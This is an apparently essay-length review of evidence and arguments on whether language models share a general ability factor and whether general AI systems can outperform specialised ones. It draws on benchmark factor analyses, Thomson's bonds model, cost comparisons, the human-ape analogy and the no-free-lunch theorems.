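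The comparison with people makes the models' abilities look somewhat more general than they are. None of the 12 tests covered spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, and similar tests correlate more. Many also had hundreds or thousands of questions, which makes scores less noisy and so raises correlations. But the average correlation among the six shortest tests was still 0.63, higher than the 0.55 to 0.60 found even among the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test.

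Zhu studied much more recent models, from a leaderboard snapshot taken in July 2026. The snapshot had 548 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, and his main results come from the 96 that had scores on all twelve tests. Most of the others lacked a score on at least one of three economic tests that few models had taken. Parallel analysis supported only one factor. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, against a threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, against a threshold of 1.57. When he extracted three factors anyway, the first still accounted for 74.5% of the common variance.

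Four of Zhu's tests were meant to reflect paid professional work or the use of tools over many steps. They did not form a separate factor, so models that did well on academic questions also tended to do well on these. Zhu then hid each of these four tests in turn and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven tests. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors did slightly better than the average with linear prediction methods, but worse with methods based on decision trees. A single number therefore captures most of the difference between these models, though possibly not all of it.

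Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 tests and found that a single factor explained 75% of the total variance. Their data came from the same leaderboard as Zhu's, so the two results aren't independent. Unlike Zhu, they interpret the result as a sign that the standard tests are redundant. To find abilities that those tests miss, they adapted three psychological tests for a benchmark called NeuroCognition. One was Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. Scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard tests. The comparison involved at most ten models, so the figure is very uncertain, but it suggests that a broader choice of tests would give a weaker general factor.

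### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer's full collection has 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, and 14 tests, but 58% of the scores are missing. To see how the general factor changed over time, he took the models with complete scores on four of the tests and grouped them by period.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
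| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He attributes the peak to laboratories all following the same recipe of larger models and more data. The share fell as the laboratories began to specialise, and it fell furthest after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

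Four models are far too few to establish the last step. With four models there can be at most three components, so even unrelated scores would give the first component at least a third of the variance. Krakauer himself says that the data can't confirm a second factor. The earlier drop, from 92% to 77% on five tests, is a little better supported because it compares two periods with seven models each. Part of the fall may also come from most models getting nearly full marks on a test, since the remaining differences are then largely noise, which doesn't correlate with anything. Even if the later figure is right, 64% on four tests is about what human-level correlations would produce, so the models of late 2024 would still have had a general factor about as strong as people's.

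Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs. After he removed it from the scores on five tests, 7 of the 10 correlations between tests were negative, and the average was −0.24. But the factor is close to an average of the scores, so the remainders must sum to about zero, and a high remainder on one test has to be offset by low ones on others. For five tests that behave alike, this alone gives an average correlation of −0.25. The negative average is therefore weak evidence that getting better at one thing makes a model worse at another. The correlations between individual pairs of tests are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming.

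### Why scores might rise together without a common ability

Among children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet know more words, because both increase with age. Comparing language models' scores raises a similar problem, since later models are better at nearly everything. Krakauer estimated how much each score rises with release date and analysed only what was left. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu's equivalent figure fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although his margin of error included no fall at all. These corrections may remove too much, because if laboratories have been raising a general ability year after year, subtracting the trend subtracts some of that ability.

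Model size has a similar effect. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 kinds of reasoning puzzle and found that one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance and correlated with model size. Controlling for size reduced the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. When he also converted the scores to a logistic scale, which stretches differences near the top and bottom, two factors, accounting for 41% and 36%, replaced the dominant one. He found almost the same shares on that scale without controlling for size, so the change of scale seems to have caused the difference. In Zhu's data, a similar conversion instead raised the first factor's share to 91.8%. The number of abilities a researcher finds can evidently depend on how the scores are expressed.

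Shared training data could also make scores rise together. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and a model that has learned more from it will answer more questions correctly in both history and biology, even if learning one subject doesn't help with the other. Companies also know which tests the public will look at, and a company that prepares its model thoroughly for all of them will raise all its scores, whether or not the model has become more capable at anything else.

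Test preparation probably isn't the only explanation. Haznitrama and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between ten models' average scores on NeuroCognition and on standard tests, and laboratories are unlikely to have prepared for these versions of the psychological tests. However, averaging obscures the low figure for picture puzzles, and ten models is again a small sample.

### Thomson's alternative

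A general factor can appear even when no general ability exists. According to *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009), the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised this as early as 1914. He supposed that the mind has many small, independent elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random selection of them. In this model, scores on two tests correlate because the tests draw on some of the same bonds.

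Suppose there are N bonds, and that two tests use fractions p₁ and p₂ of them. On average, the tests share p₁ × p₂ × N bonds. Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, sets out the resulting correlation:

r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

With 1,000 bonds, a test that uses 640 and a test that uses 360 would share about 230, and their correlation would be 0.48. A single general factor with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 on the two tests would also give 0.48, because the correlation is then the product of the loadings. The same match holds for every pair of tests, so the correlations can't show which model is right. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, likewise conclude that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, although the models imply very different things about the brain.

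A language model could have bonds, meaning many separate skills that different tasks draw on in different combinations. An arithmetic word problem requires reading, multiplication, keeping track of who has how many apples, and giving the answer in the requested form. A history question requires some of the same skills and some others. If training improves these skills separately, scores on both tests will rise without an increase in any single general intelligence.

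Tredoux thinks Thomson assumes what he is supposed to explain. He argues that a bond that can contribute to any test is already a small piece of general ability, and that the fractions of bonds that tests use are just loadings. He also objects that the steps of a hard problem depend on one another, so solving it takes coordination as well as more bonds. The statistician Cosma Shalizi has defended Thomson's argument, using it to argue that the correlations don't require a single common cause. He doesn't seriously propose that thought consists of thousands of independent abilities. *g, a statistical myth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes this caveat and adds that the argument would be more compelling with a believable rival theory that fits the data.

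The high correlations between tests across language models also weaken the case for Thomson's account. If all tests use the same fraction of the bonds, that fraction equals the correlation, so an average of 0.73 means that each test uses nearly three quarters of a model's bonds. In practice, bonds shared that widely are close to a general ability.

Shalizi suggests a way to separate the two accounts in *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010). If a few factors underlie many tests, the models' expected scores must lie on a flat surface with only that many dimensions, whereas a large number of bonds would impose no such limit. He isn't certain that the test would work. AI researchers can test for a common ability more directly than most psychologists can, by training a model on one skill and seeing whether its other skills improve. Such improvement, called transfer, is better evidence of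 a common ability than any table of correlations.

### A general factor doesn't measure the gap

Even if a single ability explains the scores, the strength of the general factor doesn't measure how far apart two systems are. Suppose three models score 50, 51 and 52 on one test and 60, 61 and 62 on another. The correlation between the tests is 1, and a single component accounts for all the variance, although the models are almost identical. The correlation would also be 1 if the models scored 10, 50 and 90 on both tests.

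Scores on the factor can't show how many times more intelligent one model is than another, because they have no true zero. Krakauer rescaled them so that the weakest model with complete scores, Llama 2 70B Chat, got 0 and the strongest got 100. GPT-4 got 58, so dividing its score by Llama 2's would make it infinitely more intelligent.

The studies also compare language models only with one another. If Krakauer had added chess to his tests and Stockfish to his models, Stockfish would have come first at chess and last at everything else, and the correlations between chess and the other tests would have fallen. A strong general factor among general models could exist whether specialists beat all of them or are far behind.

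The factor matters more for the coverage claim. Models that are better at one kind of task are usually better at many others, including some that resemble paid work. A laboratory that improves a general model can therefore expect it to get better at much of what it does, while improving Stockfish only makes it better at chess.

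## What could make a general system more capable than narrow ones?

A general system could have an advantage over narrow ones even if no single ability underlies everything it does. What it learns from one task might help with another, and its developer can spread the cost of training over many tasks. It can attempt jobs that nobody planned for and combine knowledge from different fields. People who expect strong AI to be vastly more powerful also point to humans, who have far more power than any other ape despite having fairly similar brains. Most of these arguments give more support to the coverage claim, that a general system does far more tasks for the same cost, than to the quality claim, that it beats a specialist at the specialist's own task.

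### Learning one task can help with another

Suppose a developer wants a system that writes sonnets in the style of Shakespeare. With a trillion such sonnets to learn from, it would probably be best to train a model only on those. But Shakespeare's collection has only 154 sonnets, or about 2,150 lines, which is too little text to learn English from. So the developer first trains the model on a huge collection of English text, then on the sonnets. Most of what the model needs, such as grammar, vocabulary and basic facts about the world, isn't specific to sonnets and can transfer from other texts.

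Transfer from other tasks matters most when data are scarce. Suppose a task takes a million examples to learn from scratch, but 99% of them teach things that other tasks also teach (the numbers are invented). A model that already knows those things needs only 10,000 more examples. If 20,000 are available, the general model can learn the task and a specialist trained from scratch can't. If ten million are available, both can learn it, and the general model's advantage disappears. Data are plentiful in chess, because a program can play as many games against itself as its developer can pay for. They are scarcer for translation between less common languages, and training on many languages at once improves translation for those with few translated texts.

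*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) demonstrates a simple kind of transfer. Dalla Riva trained tiny language models to predict code in Lisp, a programming language full of brackets, and varied how much of the code still had its brackets. He never told the models which code had correctly matched brackets. He then measured how much more predictable they found correct code than code with the brackets shuffled. Models that had seen no brackets scored about zero, meaning they couldn't tell the difference. The score rose to 0.46 when a tenth of the code had brackets and to 0.78 when all of it did. The models had picked up a rule that nobody taught them directly. But predicting brackets and noticing misplaced ones are closely related tasks, so the result doesn't show that learning one subject, such as law, helps with a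 distant one, such as chemistry.

Training on other tasks can also make a model worse, which researchers call negative transfer. A more basic objection is that transfer is a reason to train a system broadly, not to use a general one. Once the sonnet model works, its developer can shrink it into a model that only writes sonnets. That model is narrow by any ordinary standard, but it keeps the benefit of the broad training.

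Defenders of general systems can reply that the developer still needed a general model to make this specialist, and that anyone with the general model can make specialists for many other tasks. That seems right, but then the general model's advantage is that it makes good specialists easy to produce, and it may not outperform them at any task.

### An ideal generalist matches every specialist

Dalla Riva also proved a theorem about the best that a general model could do. It depends on which situations a system has to tell apart. A machine that sorts post by address doesn't need to distinguish a tax bill from a love letter, but a program that looks for tax bills does.

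The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Even a perfect predictor makes some errors, because text is partly unpredictable. A model's excess error is whatever it adds to that minimum, so it can't be less than zero.
2. The best achievable excess error is zero only if the model tells apart every pair of situations that the task requires it to.
3. A generalist's excess error on an equal mix of tasks is the average of its excess errors on the separate tasks. Since none of these can be negative, the average can be zero only if every one of them is zero.

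A generalist with no excess error on the mix therefore does as well as any specialist on that specialist's own task. A specialist that ignores a distinction it doesn't need, as the post sorter does, will make extra errors on any task that depends on that distinction.

The theorem guarantees that the generalist will match the specialist on the specialist's own task, but not that it will do better. The generalist does better only when the work includes something the specialist wasn't built for, so the theorem supports the coverage claim but not the quality claim.

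It also assumes that the generalist has enough capacity to learn everything the tasks require. Suppose there are ten tasks, each requiring 100 distinctions, and a model can learn 500. A model that specializes in one task has room to spare. If the tasks have nothing in common, a generalist needs 1,000 distinctions and has to leave out half. If all ten tasks share 80 of their 100 distinctions, it needs only 280 (the 80 shared ones and 20 more for each task), which fit. Overlap between tasks therefore reduces the capacity a generalist needs, as well as the number of examples.

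A larger model can learn more distinctions, but Dalla Riva points out that broader training data can also add distinctions to learn, so size alone doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds. The theorem also doesn't show that ordinary training would find the ideal generalist, or that a model that has learned the right distinctions will use them well in its answers. It doesn't account for the cost of a model large enough to learn everything.

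### Sharing the cost of training

Cost is where the largest ratios come from. Suppose that building a specialist costs $1 trillion for each task, whether the task is translating, stacking boxes or driving. Suppose also that a general system costs $999 billion to build, plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task. These figures are invented and deliberately enormous. For n tasks, the costs in billions of dollars are:

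specialists = 1,000 × n

general system = 999 + n

| Number of tasks | Specialists | General system | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | 1 |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion | 9.9 |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion | 91 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 trillion | $1.999 trillion | 500 |

A specialist and a general system cost the same when there is only one task, but covering a thousand tasks with specialists costs 500 times as much as covering them with one general system. A budget of $2 trillion would buy either two specialists or one general system adapted to 1,001 tasks.

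The example assumes that the general system is only as good as the specialists at each task, such as translating or driving, so the factor of 500 comes entirely from cost and coverage. Someone who saw only the effects might still call the general system a leap in power. Companies using specialists would automate the most profitable tasks first and the others over decades, whereas companies building the general system would automate almost nothing until they had spent $999 billion, and then a great deal very quickly. In practice the change would probably be less abrupt, since systems can become more general gradually and be useful along the way.

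The ratio depends entirely on the assumed numbers. At these prices it can't exceed 1,000, however many tasks there are, because a specialist costs 1,000 times as much as adapting the general system to one more task. The next table keeps the thousand tasks and the $999 billion for the general system, but changes the prices of a specialist and of each adaptation.

| Cost of each specialist | Cost of each adaptation | Specialists' total cost relative to the general system's |
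|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | 500 times |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | 9.9 times |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | 5 times |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | 0.5 times |

In the last row, the specialists cost half as much as the general system. Using this argument to predict an advantage of several orders of magnitude therefore requires evidence that specialists are very expensive to build separately and that general systems are very cheap to adapt.

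The first condition is doubtful if specialists can share costs too. Their developers can reuse code, data and training methods, or start from the same general model, as the developer of the sonnet system did. Then the two columns of the first table describe nearly the same thing. The example also leaves out the cost of running the systems, which may give small specialists an advantage on tasks that people do millions of times a day.

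Still, the first condition looks more plausible now than it did before large language models. When training a model took little computing power, training a new one for each task wasted little. Leading models now take so much computing power to train that starting over for each task would be extremely wasteful, and adapting an existing model usually takes only a small fraction of what training it did.

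### Tasks nobody planned for

A general model can start on a new task as soon as a user explains what is needed, sometimes with a few examples in the request. Before a narrow system can do the same task, someone has to notice the task, describe it, collect examples and build the system.

A general system can be more useful than narrow ones for tasks that are urgent or rare, because each specialist takes time and money to build. If a government announces a grant scheme with a three-month deadline and a specialist takes six months to build, the specialist will be too late to help. Specialists for rare tasks cost too much to be worth building. Suppose an office handles 1,000 requests a month, of which 900 fall into 50 familiar types and the other 100 are all different. It might be worth building 50 specialists for the familiar requests. For the others, the office would need 100 new specialists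 every month and would use each one only once.

A general system's clearest advantage is probably that it can attempt tasks for which nobody has built a specialist. But it may not do them well. Dalla Riva proved that a model which learns only the distinctions its training requires will make avoidable errors on any new task that depends on other distinctions. Rewording the request can't fix this, because the model responds identically to situations it hasn't learned to distinguish, whatever the prompt. He also showed that two models can do equally well on the training tasks but disagree on a new one, so good results on familiar tasks don't guarantee good results on new ones.

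His experiments show the same pattern. Small models trained on English, French and German were worse at predicting text in Italian and Finnish, which they hadn't seen, and worse still on the Voynich manuscript, a medieval book in an undeciphered script.

A general system's advantage on unforeseen tasks depends on how unfamiliar those tasks are. Many tasks are new only in that nobody has done that exact job before. An unusual insurance claim still involves reading a policy, checking dates and writing a letter, and a model that does these things well can probably handle it. A task is much harder if it requires a distinction that was absent from the model's training.

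The advantage would also shrink if developers could build specialists faster. The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed that automated AI services could produce new specialised services on demand. If that took minutes instead of months, few tasks would lack a specialist, though a system that can build a specialist for almost any task seems fairly general itself.

### Problems that require several fields at once

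Some problems don't divide neatly into tasks for different specialists. Suppose an engineer designing a tidal power station chooses the turbines that produce the most electricity, but these kill too many fish. The regulator then limits when they can run, which reduces revenue and makes smaller turbines the better choice. Someone who understood the engineering, ecology, law and economics together could have seen this at the start. Four specialists working in turn might have to redo the design several times, and they might never find the best one if each optimised only their own part.

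Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, gives a reason to expect this difficulty. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), he observes that splitting one processor into ten parts with limited communication between them can't improve performance on any problem and makes it considerably worse on many. The parts have the same total computing power as the original processor, but each lacks information that the others have.

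Narrow systems would struggle to cover every combination of fields because there are so many. Twenty fields form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. If each combination needed its own specialist, covering them would soon take far more work than covering the twenty fields.

However, human specialists build airliners that no single person fully understands, by dividing up the work and agreeing on how the parts should fit together. Yudkowsky's point about processors also applies to systems of the same total size. A collection of specialized systems could make up for poor communication by having more computing power than the general system.

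The success of teams of human experts doesn't show that narrow systems could cooperate as well, because each expert is a general system that has specialised. An aircraft engineer can also read a contract, follow an accountant's explanation and notice that a colleague has misunderstood her. The chess engine Stockfish can't do any of this. A collection of narrow systems would need something to divide up the problem and recognise when one part of the answer affects another. If that takes a broad understanding of every field involved, a general system would have to coordinate the collection.

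### People and apes

The arguments so far concern skill, cost and the range of tasks. Some of the largest claims about strong AI come from the comparison with apes, which is about power over the world.

In *Superintelligence* (2009), an essay that shares its title with his later book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom attributes humanity's dominance to the ingenuity of its brains, not to strong muscles or sharp teeth. He adds that brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. The book extends the argument to machines. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of the book (2014), the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves, and our fate might similarly come to depend on machines that surpass us in general intelligence.

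Bostrom also thinks that the range of human ability is narrow compared with how far machines must progress to reach it. *Nick Bostrom TED Talk*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, quotes him predicting that AI will take many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a "village idiot", but will pass the physicist Ed Witten only moments later.

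Human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains. Yudkowsky thinks the difference in size matters less than the difference in how the brains work. Natural selection can change the size of an organ fairly quickly, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, had been enough to produce a human, it would probably have taken much less time. He concludes that most of the gain in intelligence came from better mental processes, and that evolution didn't need to make the brain 100 times larger to accommodate them.

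Yudkowsky also draws on the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. When our ancestors' brains became more efficient, they could have shrunk to save energy. They grew instead, which suggests that extra thinking was still worth the energy it used. This is reasonable evidence that the benefits of intelligence didn't run out early in human evolution, but, as he acknowledges, we can infer very little from it about how large those benefits were.

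*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes our ancestors as developing increasingly complex mental systems without general intelligence, until a way to combine them happened to evolve. On this account, narrow abilities could accumulate for a very long time before one further step made them far more powerful.

But Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to develop in the same order. Human designers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and aim for generality from the beginning, so he thought a successful project would more likely start with a primitive general intelligence and improve it. Language models have followed roughly that path, since the first ones were already broad but did most things badly. If generality comes first and skill follows gradually, AI needn't repeat the sudden gain that he attributes to human evolution.

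### Was it intelligence or culture?

A single human being, without tools or anything learned from others, isn't much more powerful than a chimpanzee. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that our species owes its dominance mainly to culture, the knowledge that people pass on to one another. He describes European explorers who starved where local people had lived for thousands of years, because the explorers didn't know how to find or prepare the food. He also cites tests in which children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees at reasoning about space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning from a demonstration. Older children would beat the chimpanzees at everything, but they would also have spent more years learning from other people.

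Culture could make one group far more powerful than another even if their individuals are equally intelligent. Suppose each generation improves on what it was taught by 1%. If each passes on everything it knows, knowledge grows about 21,000-fold in 1,000 generations, but if each has to start again, none gets more than 1% ahead of the first.

Yudkowsky accepts that the more credit we give to writing and large populations for an achievement such as nuclear weapons, the less we can give to better brains. One of his answers to this objection is that culture itself depends on intelligence. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they probably wouldn't understand linear algebra after a million years of trying. The contributions of culture and individual ability may therefore be impossible to separate, just as it makes no sense to ask whether a field's length or its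 width contributes most of its area.

Henrich's sceptical readers might grant this and still say that the gain happened only once, when our ancestors became able to accumulate knowledge, and that no later improvement can have the same effect. Yudkowsky replies that people may have barely begun to benefit from this ability, because we pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, whereas AI systems could copy theirs exactly. But he adds that although a thousand individuals who pass on 1% of what they learn might outdo 100 million who pass on nothing, it doesn't follow that a thousand who pass on everything would outdo 100 million who pass on 1%. The printing press may support his reply, though, because it seems to have brought larger gains than writing or speech did, which would be surprising if the first step brought most of the benefit.

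He thinks it very unlikely that all the big steps have already happened, but concedes that records of past growth can hardly show whether he is right. His point about copying also gives little reason to expect general systems to be more capable than narrow ones, because developers can copy a narrow system just as exactly.

Differences among people are harder to explain by culture, since people in the same society have access to much the same knowledge. Yudkowsky notes that the mathematician John von Neumann produced far more than twice as much science as an average person of his time, with a brain less than twice as large. A large group can't always match one very able person either. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a team of thousands of people who voted on their moves. These examples show that individual ability matters a great deal for some kinds of work, but not that generality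 is responsible, since Kasparov's advantage was in one game.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objects to the comparison for a different reason. In a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he argues that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees mainly for technology, science or the ability to accumulate culture, so it wouldn't be surprising if simple changes to a chimpanzee made it much better at these things. Developers, by contrast, already try to make each AI system as useful as they can, so they should find most of the simple improvements before they reach strong AI. If so, the systems that come just before strong AI would be nearly as useful as strong AI, rather than as far behind it as chimpanzees are behind us.

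Advocates answer that evolution selected people for making stone tools, finding food and outwitting one another, yet the resulting brain could also learn nuclear engineering. They take this as evidence that some mental abilities apply very widely, and that a modest change in design can produce them. Christiano could accept both points and still expect developers to find such changes gradually, because developers, unlike evolution, are looking for them.

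Unlike our early ancestors, a language model trained on much of the world's writing starts with access to a large part of the knowledge human culture has accumulated. If people owe most of their lead over apes to that knowledge, today's models have already received much of the benefit, and a stronger model can't gain it again.

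## Why might specialised systems keep the advantage?

Some researchers expect the strongest AI systems to be specialists, however much general models improve. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, set out the case in February 2026. One of the co-authors is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who spent years as an AI researcher at Meta. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

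1. Human intelligence isn't general. Evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and we are poor at most others.
2. Every system has limited energy, time and memory. The more tasks it spreads them over, the less it has for each.
3. The best system for an important task will therefore be one that concentrates on that task.
4. Researchers should stop aiming for generality and aim for systems that learn new, useful tasks quickly.

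Their favourite example is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't also fold our laundry. They expect a system that did both to be worse at protein folding than a specialist such as AlphaFold and worse at laundry than a laundry robot. If they are right, the quality claim is false for any task that has a specialist system. The coverage claim could still be true, though they don't think AI has to be general to be extremely useful.

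### Is human intelligence general?

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that we feel general because we can't perceive our own blind spots. In their view, Magnus Carlsen, whom many people regard as the greatest chess player of all time, isn't objectively good at chess and seems good only because other people are worse. Computers play far better than he does, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. They add that some animals navigate by echo, which people can't do at a high level, and that the tasks we find easiest, such as walking, are among the hardest for machines.

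The example shows that people aren't the best possible chess players, but skill at one task is different from the ability to do many. Carlsen can also drive, cook and read a contract, which a chess engine can't do. Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that these are all human activities, so listing them is bound to make humans look versatile.

LeCun had made the same argument on a podcast, which led to a public dispute in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that human generality is an illusion and that people are terrible at chess because they lack the memory to explore enough moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence".

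Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, is success across every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis meant something weaker by "general". He thinks a general system's architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thinks human brains and large AI models come close to being Turing machines, which are idealised computers with enough memory to run any program. He accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat. He found it amazing that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

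Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people aren't general in either sense. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, its limited memory, time and attention restrict it to a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

That seems a good answer to the point about Turing machines. A cheap laptop is also roughly a Turing machine, but we can infer very little from this about what it can do well in a limited time. But "a tiny fraction of all possible problems" isn't much of a restriction. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so there are 2^1024, or about 10^308, different rules for turning the answers into a single yes or no. Nearly all of these rules are arbitrary lists that nobody would want to learn, so a system could fail at almost every possible problem and still do every task that anyone cares about.

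Hassabis's point about inventing chess is a bigger problem for the first premise. People design airliners even though evolution didn't select our ancestors for it, so people can evidently adapt to tasks well outside the range they evolved to handle.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on a mathematical result. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved it for search methods, which try one candidate after another in the hope of finding a good one. A problem, in their sense, is a function f that gives every candidate a score. For any two search methods a and b, and any number of tries m:

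average performance of a after m tries = average performance of b after m tries

The average gives equal weight to every possible f. The numbers of candidates and possible scores are finite, neither method tries the same candidate twice, and performance depends only on the scores found. So if method a beats method b on some problems, b must beat a on others by enough to make up for it. On average, random search does as well as any other method.

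For example, suppose two of four boxes in a row contain prizes, which gives six possible arrangements. One method opens the middle boxes first (2, 3, 1, 4), and another opens the end boxes first (1, 4, 2, 3). The table gives the number of boxes each method has to open to find a prize.

| Boxes with prizes | Middle first | Ends first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 2 |
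| 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

Both methods need 10 openings in total, or 1.67 on average. Any other order would also need 10, and so would a method that chose each box based on what it had already found.

A similar theorem holds for learning methods, which use examples to predict cases they haven't seen. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of an unknown rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. The rule turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. These examples fit 19^16 rules, and each possible answer for 0 comes from exactly one nineteenth of them. If all rules are equally likely, the examples don't help predict the answer for 0, though most people would guess 0.

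Researchers often choose between learning methods by testing each one on data they held back and picking the one that does best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, concludes that picking the one that does worst would work equally well, averaged over all possible problems.

### Why the theorem doesn't settle the matter

Nobody faces all possible problems with equal probability, so a method can outperform others on average if it suits the problems that are more likely to occur. If the person who hides the prizes always puts them in neighbouring boxes, only the first three rows of the table can occur. The middle-first method then needs 1.33 openings on average, while the ends-first method needs 2.

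Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that search methods all do equally well on average if and only if shuffling the scores among the candidates never makes a problem more or less likely. Problems in practice are unlikely to meet this condition, because similar candidates tend to have similar scores, and shuffling would destroy that pattern. For example, baking a loaf one degree hotter doesn't turn it from perfect to inedible.

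Many real problems also have structure in common. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that almost all possible datasets are random and can't be compressed, whereas real ones can usually be compressed. They rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and gave them to neural networks designed for photographs. The networks found real patterns even though the tables had no spatial structure. Language models also favoured simple number sequences over complicated ones, even before any training. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simple patterns can handle many unrelated problems, and that the theorem doesn't show that each problem needs its own specialised learner.

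Wolpert would accept that real problems aren't evenly distributed. He says the even distribution is a mathematical tool that was never meant to describe the world. But he warns that knowing the distribution is uneven isn't enough to choose a method. Someone who recommends a method still has to argue that it suits the problems that occur.

That warning applies to specialists as well as generalists, so the theorem gives specialists no advantage. Averaged over all possible problems, AlphaFold's training method is no better than guessing. The theorem rules out a learner that beats every other on every problem, but strong AI as defined here only has to handle nearly all the intellectual tasks people can do. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses the theorem to argue that any claim about general learning presupposes some range of tasks. This is a good reason to specify the range, but it doesn't limit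 how wide the range can be.

Ebtekar and colleagues have a more useful result about when a specialist can win. They study an ideal learner that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. They prove that a rival can predict better only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. A program for forecasting tides, for example, might have an advantage because its author built in the moon's orbit. But the learner can use all the information that already exists where it runs, so if that includes the orbit, the tide program has little advantage left. No real computer can run this learner, and the proof doesn't account for how much computation is needed. Goldfeder and colleagues have a stronger argument on that point.

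### Limited resources

Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of energy. A system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few will do better at those few. This is true, but it's a separate argument, because the theorem doesn't mention energy and would still hold if computing used none.

The specialist's advantage also depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on training a model for 1,000 tasks (the numbers are invented). If the tasks share nothing, each gets $1 million of training, and a $10 million specialist should win easily. If half the money goes on skills that every task needs, such as understanding language, each task benefits from that $500 million plus $500,000 of its own. The $10 million specialist would then probably lose, unless its developer also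 started from a general model.

Goldfeder and colleagues are probably right that a specialised system beats a general one when their budgets are equal and the general system's tasks don't usefully overlap. But companies spend far more on leading general models than on most specialised systems, and the tasks do overlap.

### When one task harms another

Breadth may also lead to negative transfer, in which training on one task harms performance on another. Goldfeder and colleagues mention two causes, competition for limited capacity and conflicting adjustments during training. A neural network learns through many small changes to its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. On an English invoice, "1,500" means fifteen hundred, but on a German one it means one and a half, so English and German examples push the parameters towards different readings. A small network might end up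 bad at both, while a larger one could learn to check the language first.

*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training a language model on mathematics alone raised its average score on puzzles from 9.07% to 21.13% but lowered its coding score from 67.46% to 29.59%. This result shows that specialising can severely damage other skills, but it does not show that learning several skills together makes a model worse at each.

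Experiments that train one model on several subjects are more relevant. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared a model trained jointly on mathematics, coding, science, following instructions and using tools with a model made by merging five specialists, one for each subject. The jointly trained model did about as well as the merged one and took less computing time. On one test of tool use, both beat the tool-use specialist. Training on mathematics, coding or science also helped with the other two, and the mathematics specialist did better on science questions than the science specialist.

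*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) also found that mathematics, coding and science gained from training on other subjects, but logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables gained little and mostly needed training of their own. Even in mathematics and coding, the hardest tests improved much less than the easier ones.

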